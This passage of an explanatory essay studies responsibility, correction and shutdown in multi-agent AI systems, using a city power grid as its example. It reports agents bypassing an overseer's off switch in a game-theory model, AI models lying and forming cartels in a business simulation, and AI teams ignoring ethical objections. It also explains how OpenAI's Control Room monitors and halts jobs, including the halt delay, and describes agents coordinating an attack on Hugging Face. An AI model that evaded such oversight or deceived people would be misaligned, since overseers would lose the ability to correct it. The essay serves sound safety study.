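Responsibility can be just as hard to settle when every service stays within its job. Suppose the poor forecast, late bid and half-empty battery that caused the hospital blackout each left the city 20 megawatts short, for a total shortfall of 60. If the city had 50 megawatts in reserve, correcting any one mistake would have prevented the blackout. If it had only 30, correcting one mistake would still have left a shortfall of 40, more than the reserve could cover, and each firm could truthfully say that the hospital would have lost power even without its mistake.

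In such cases, some lawyers ask whether a mistake was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to cause the harm. With 30 megawatts in reserve, any two of the three mistakes were enough but no single mistake was, so all three firms count as causes. Separate services make this easier to check, because engineers can replay the evening from stored messages and correct one output at a time. A replay is less reliable with language models, which may act differently the second time.

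Even when the causes are known, responsibility still has to be divided. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves that once the joint autonomy of a group of people and AI agents passes a certain threshold, no method can assign all the responsibility and meet two conditions for fairness. A party can bear responsibility only if it affected the outcome, and its share can be no larger than a score for how much it could have known. If the three firms score 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the total is 1.2, and shares of 42, 33 and 25 per cent meet both conditions. If they score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, they can bear at most 70 per cent between them, and nobody is responsible for the other 30 per cent.

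The law can avoid this result by dropping the condition about knowledge. Many legal systems do so for dangerous activities such as blasting, where the firm pays for the damage even if it took every reasonable precaution. The city could make one firm liable to the hospital for any blackout and let that firm recover its costs from the others by contract. The hospital would be paid, but the firm might have to pay for something it could not have foreseen.

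### Correcting one part can upset another

If the forecasting service is at fault, the engineers can replace it without touching the other four. This is an advantage over a single large model, where training to fix one ability may change others. But the other services may have adapted to the fault. Suppose the forecast has been 20 megawatts too low for a year, and the bidding service has learned to add 20. When the engineers install an accurate forecaster, the bidding service will buy 20 megawatts too much every hour until it learns to stop.

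When many agents run on one model, its developer can correct them all at once. In Vending Bench Arena, Claude models lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this to training for business tasks and for resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8. Anderson warns, however, that agents trained to resist exploitation by other agents may hold on to their current goals more firmly and become less corrigible.

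People also steer AI systems by training standards into them, but these standards can get lost when agents divide the work. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model on 12 tasks. In ten tasks, an AI consultancy advised a client on a problem, such as raising a bank's profits from loans, that had once led a real company into trouble with a US regulator. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender or a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

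With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics. Single agents led by 2.92 points on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of that lead came from refusals to do the work, but 2.27 points remained after the researchers removed them. An AI model did this scoring, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the consultancy proposals, without telling them who had produced each one. These raters gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

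The transcripts contain clues to how the teams went wrong. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering them. Other agents ignored those that objected, then stopped emailing them. In the software teams, reviewers often ran the existing tests and approved the work. One agent that had designed a balanced news recommender approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation. Adding simple reviews did not close the gap, and team size and structure made little difference across 90 sampled arrangements.

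With a better model, Opus 4.5, the gap on a scale from 0 to 1 shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 for the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 for the sepsis system, but stayed at 0.14 for the news recommender. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in OpenAI's GPT models, partly because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone. The effect therefore depends on the model and the task. Narrow services are worse off in one respect. An AI that only buys parts has no ethical training that could lead it to object, so whoever divides the work has to write every important limit into each piece.

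### Agents that accept an off switch alone but not together

Correction is easier if the AI systems accept it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives a reason why a single agent might do so. The agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or stop the action. It receives the same payoff as the person, but is unsure what that payoff will be. Suppose it sees a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. A person who knows the action's value will approve it only if it is good, so waiting is worth 6 on average.

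Real people sometimes choose badly, so an agent that is confident enough will expect to do better by acting without them. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) examines what happens when two agents share an imperfect overseer. In its example, two agents each control one of a company's advertising campaigns, and a marketing manager has an off switch. Each agent can bypass the switch and launch its campaign, wait for the manager's decision, or cancel the campaign.

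Each agent's payoff is the company's profit, but the two disagree about which campaign will be profitable. Each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 on average and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40 per cent of the budget and the second 60 per cent, and the company's profit is the average of the two campaigns' profits, weighted by their budget shares.

If the other campaign is cancelled, each agent prefers to wait, because it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. Each agent is therefore corrigible by itself. When neither cancels, they expect the following profits, with agent 1's estimate first:

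| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Agent 1 expects more from launching than from waiting, whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 would wait if agent 1 did, but it can predict that agent 1 will launch, in which case it expects 0.10 from launching and only 0.03 from waiting. So both launch and bypass the manager, although each would have expected a higher profit if both had waited. If an agent waits, the manager may run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. Launching ensures that the agent's own campaign gets part of the budget.

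The problem disappears if the profits of the two campaigns add up. Agent 2's campaign then adds the same amount to each of agent 1's options, so waiting is still agent 1's best option. Agrawal and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of agents, but a small interaction between the campaigns can change the outcome. Given the uncertainty in their example, an agent waits only if the expected value of its action is between −0.5 and 0.5. Suppose that value is 0.4, and running both campaigns brings an extra 0.15. The action is then worth 0.55 whenever the other agent acts, so the agent no longer waits. The city's services interact in a similar way, because discharging the batteries is worth more when the bidding service has bought too little power.

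An earlier version of the paper gives an informal example with two overseers, the governments of two countries that run AI systems for cyber defence. Agrawal and colleagues chose payoffs that give each system 6 if both wait for their governments and 3 if both act without waiting. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the one that waited gets 2. If the other system acts with probability p, waiting is worth 6 − 4p and acting is worth 4 − p, so a system should wait as long as p is below two thirds. The two governments could therefore solve the problem by reassuring each other that their systems will wait. Reassurance would not help with the advertising campaigns, because agent 1 would launch even if it were certain that agent 2 would wait.

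The formal analysis mostly covers two agents that choose at the same moment and cannot communicate. Communication might make the outcome better or worse. The result also requires agents that can predict each other's choices and get past the off switch. A general-purpose agent with wide access to a company's computers might do both, but a battery controller can do neither if an engineer can cut its connection to the batteries.

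### Switching off the city's electricity services

The city's engineers can disconnect any of the five services, and none of the services will resist. Suppose doing the work by hand takes one engineer for forecasting, two for bidding, two for the batteries, two for repairs and one for buying parts, and six engineers are on shift. They can take over any three services at once, but taking over all five would require eight engineers, so the city cannot switch off the whole system and keep its lights on.

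The timing of a shutdown also matters, because cutting off the batteries at six on the hot Tuesday in July would have removed nearly a tenth of the city's power within a second. Each service therefore needs its own definition of "off". The battery service might hold its current output until an engineer takes over, while the buying service can stop placing orders.

The city could keep the ability to stop the AI systems by employing two more engineers on each shift and running the grid by hand for a day every few months. It would pay for this every year and see no benefit in years without an emergency. A council short of money could easily cut the extra engineers, and those who remained would gradually lose the skill of running the grid by hand.

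Restarting a paused part of a system can also be dangerous. OpenAI reported an incident in the automated systems that assign computers to its models. A protective circuit breaker had paused some of the scheduling, but other programs kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the breaker released, all the changes ran at once and took several of the engines that run the models out of service, causing about 30 minutes of disruption. These were narrow programs doing routine jobs, so the incident is good evidence that stopping one part of such a system can disrupt the rest.

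### A halt system inside one company

Stopping many agents is much easier when they all depend on something that one company controls. OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI's Control Room can stop models in training. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the models in training. Depending on the risk, they either raise an alert or pause the job themselves by sending its identification number to Control Room. A model has to request computation each time it continues its work, and the software that supplies the computation refuses the request if the job no longer has permission. A pause takes effect after a delay because this software keeps a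 temporary copy of the permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten that delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone disables or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again.

A system with no central planner can still depend on a single supplier, which can stop it without identifying a leader or understanding a plan. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had no central planner, but they all got their computation from OpenAI, so the company could have stopped them all at once without finding out which ones were coordinating.

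The 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitor decides to intervene. The July agents had been exchanging messages for days before OpenAI stopped them. Even a short delay can allow harm, since a program sending 30 requests a second could send 1,050 before the halt took effect. Cutting off a model's output would not stop programs it had already started on another company's computers. OpenAI's public products have separate shutdown arrangements.

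Refusing all requests after a failure is a sensible default for research, where a day without results does little harm, but in the city it would cause a blackout.

### Control across many companies

No single company could halt a system whose parts have many owners. The few companies behind the most widely used models could together stop a large share of today's prominent agents, which is the closest thing to a shared off switch. They could not stop downloaded models, or narrow services that run on a firm's own equipment, such as the city's battery controller. A shared off switch would therefore stop many of the more capable agents but miss most of the narrow ones, so local off switches matter more for those.

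Companies would also have to act at nearly the same time. Suppose ten companies each run part of a system, and each has a 95 per cent chance of responding quickly to a request to halt. The chance that all ten do so is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If general-purpose agents can move their work to whichever company is slowest to halt, stopping nine out of ten may achieve little. A halt also costs each company money, and the first to stop could lose customers to the rest. Someone would need the authority to order a halt, a current list of what was running and who owned it, and a prior agreement on which services had to continue.

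Electricity companies already have an arrangement like this. After a 2003 blackout left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power, Congress provided for mandatory reliability standards in 2005. Under those standards, reliability coordinators watch over large regions of the grid, but they do not run the power companies or plan their business. They can order a company to change its output or cut off customers, and the company must obey unless the order is unsafe, illegal or physically impossible. A similar system for AI agents would be harder to build, because power companies share a physical network with known members, while agents can connect over the internet and new ones appear every day. Attackers would also have a strong reason to target a body that could halt all the agents, and people could misuse its power.

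### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets the most detailed duties. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, and the system must then halt in a safe state. Organisations that use such a system must monitor it and suspend it if they have reason to think it is dangerous. These duties take effect in stages, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing many of them.

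AI that serves as a safety component in electricity supply counts as high-risk under the Act. The city's battery service might qualify, but the parts buyer probably would not. Firms that supply components for a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and access it needs. This helps when one firm assembles the whole product, but less when five firms sell separate services that affect one another only through prices and forecasts. Each service could have a stop button that satisfied the law, but the city would still need two more engineers to be able to press them all.

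American law requires less on shutdown. Since January 2026, California has required the developers of the largest AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but only the copies they controlled. They would also have had to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.
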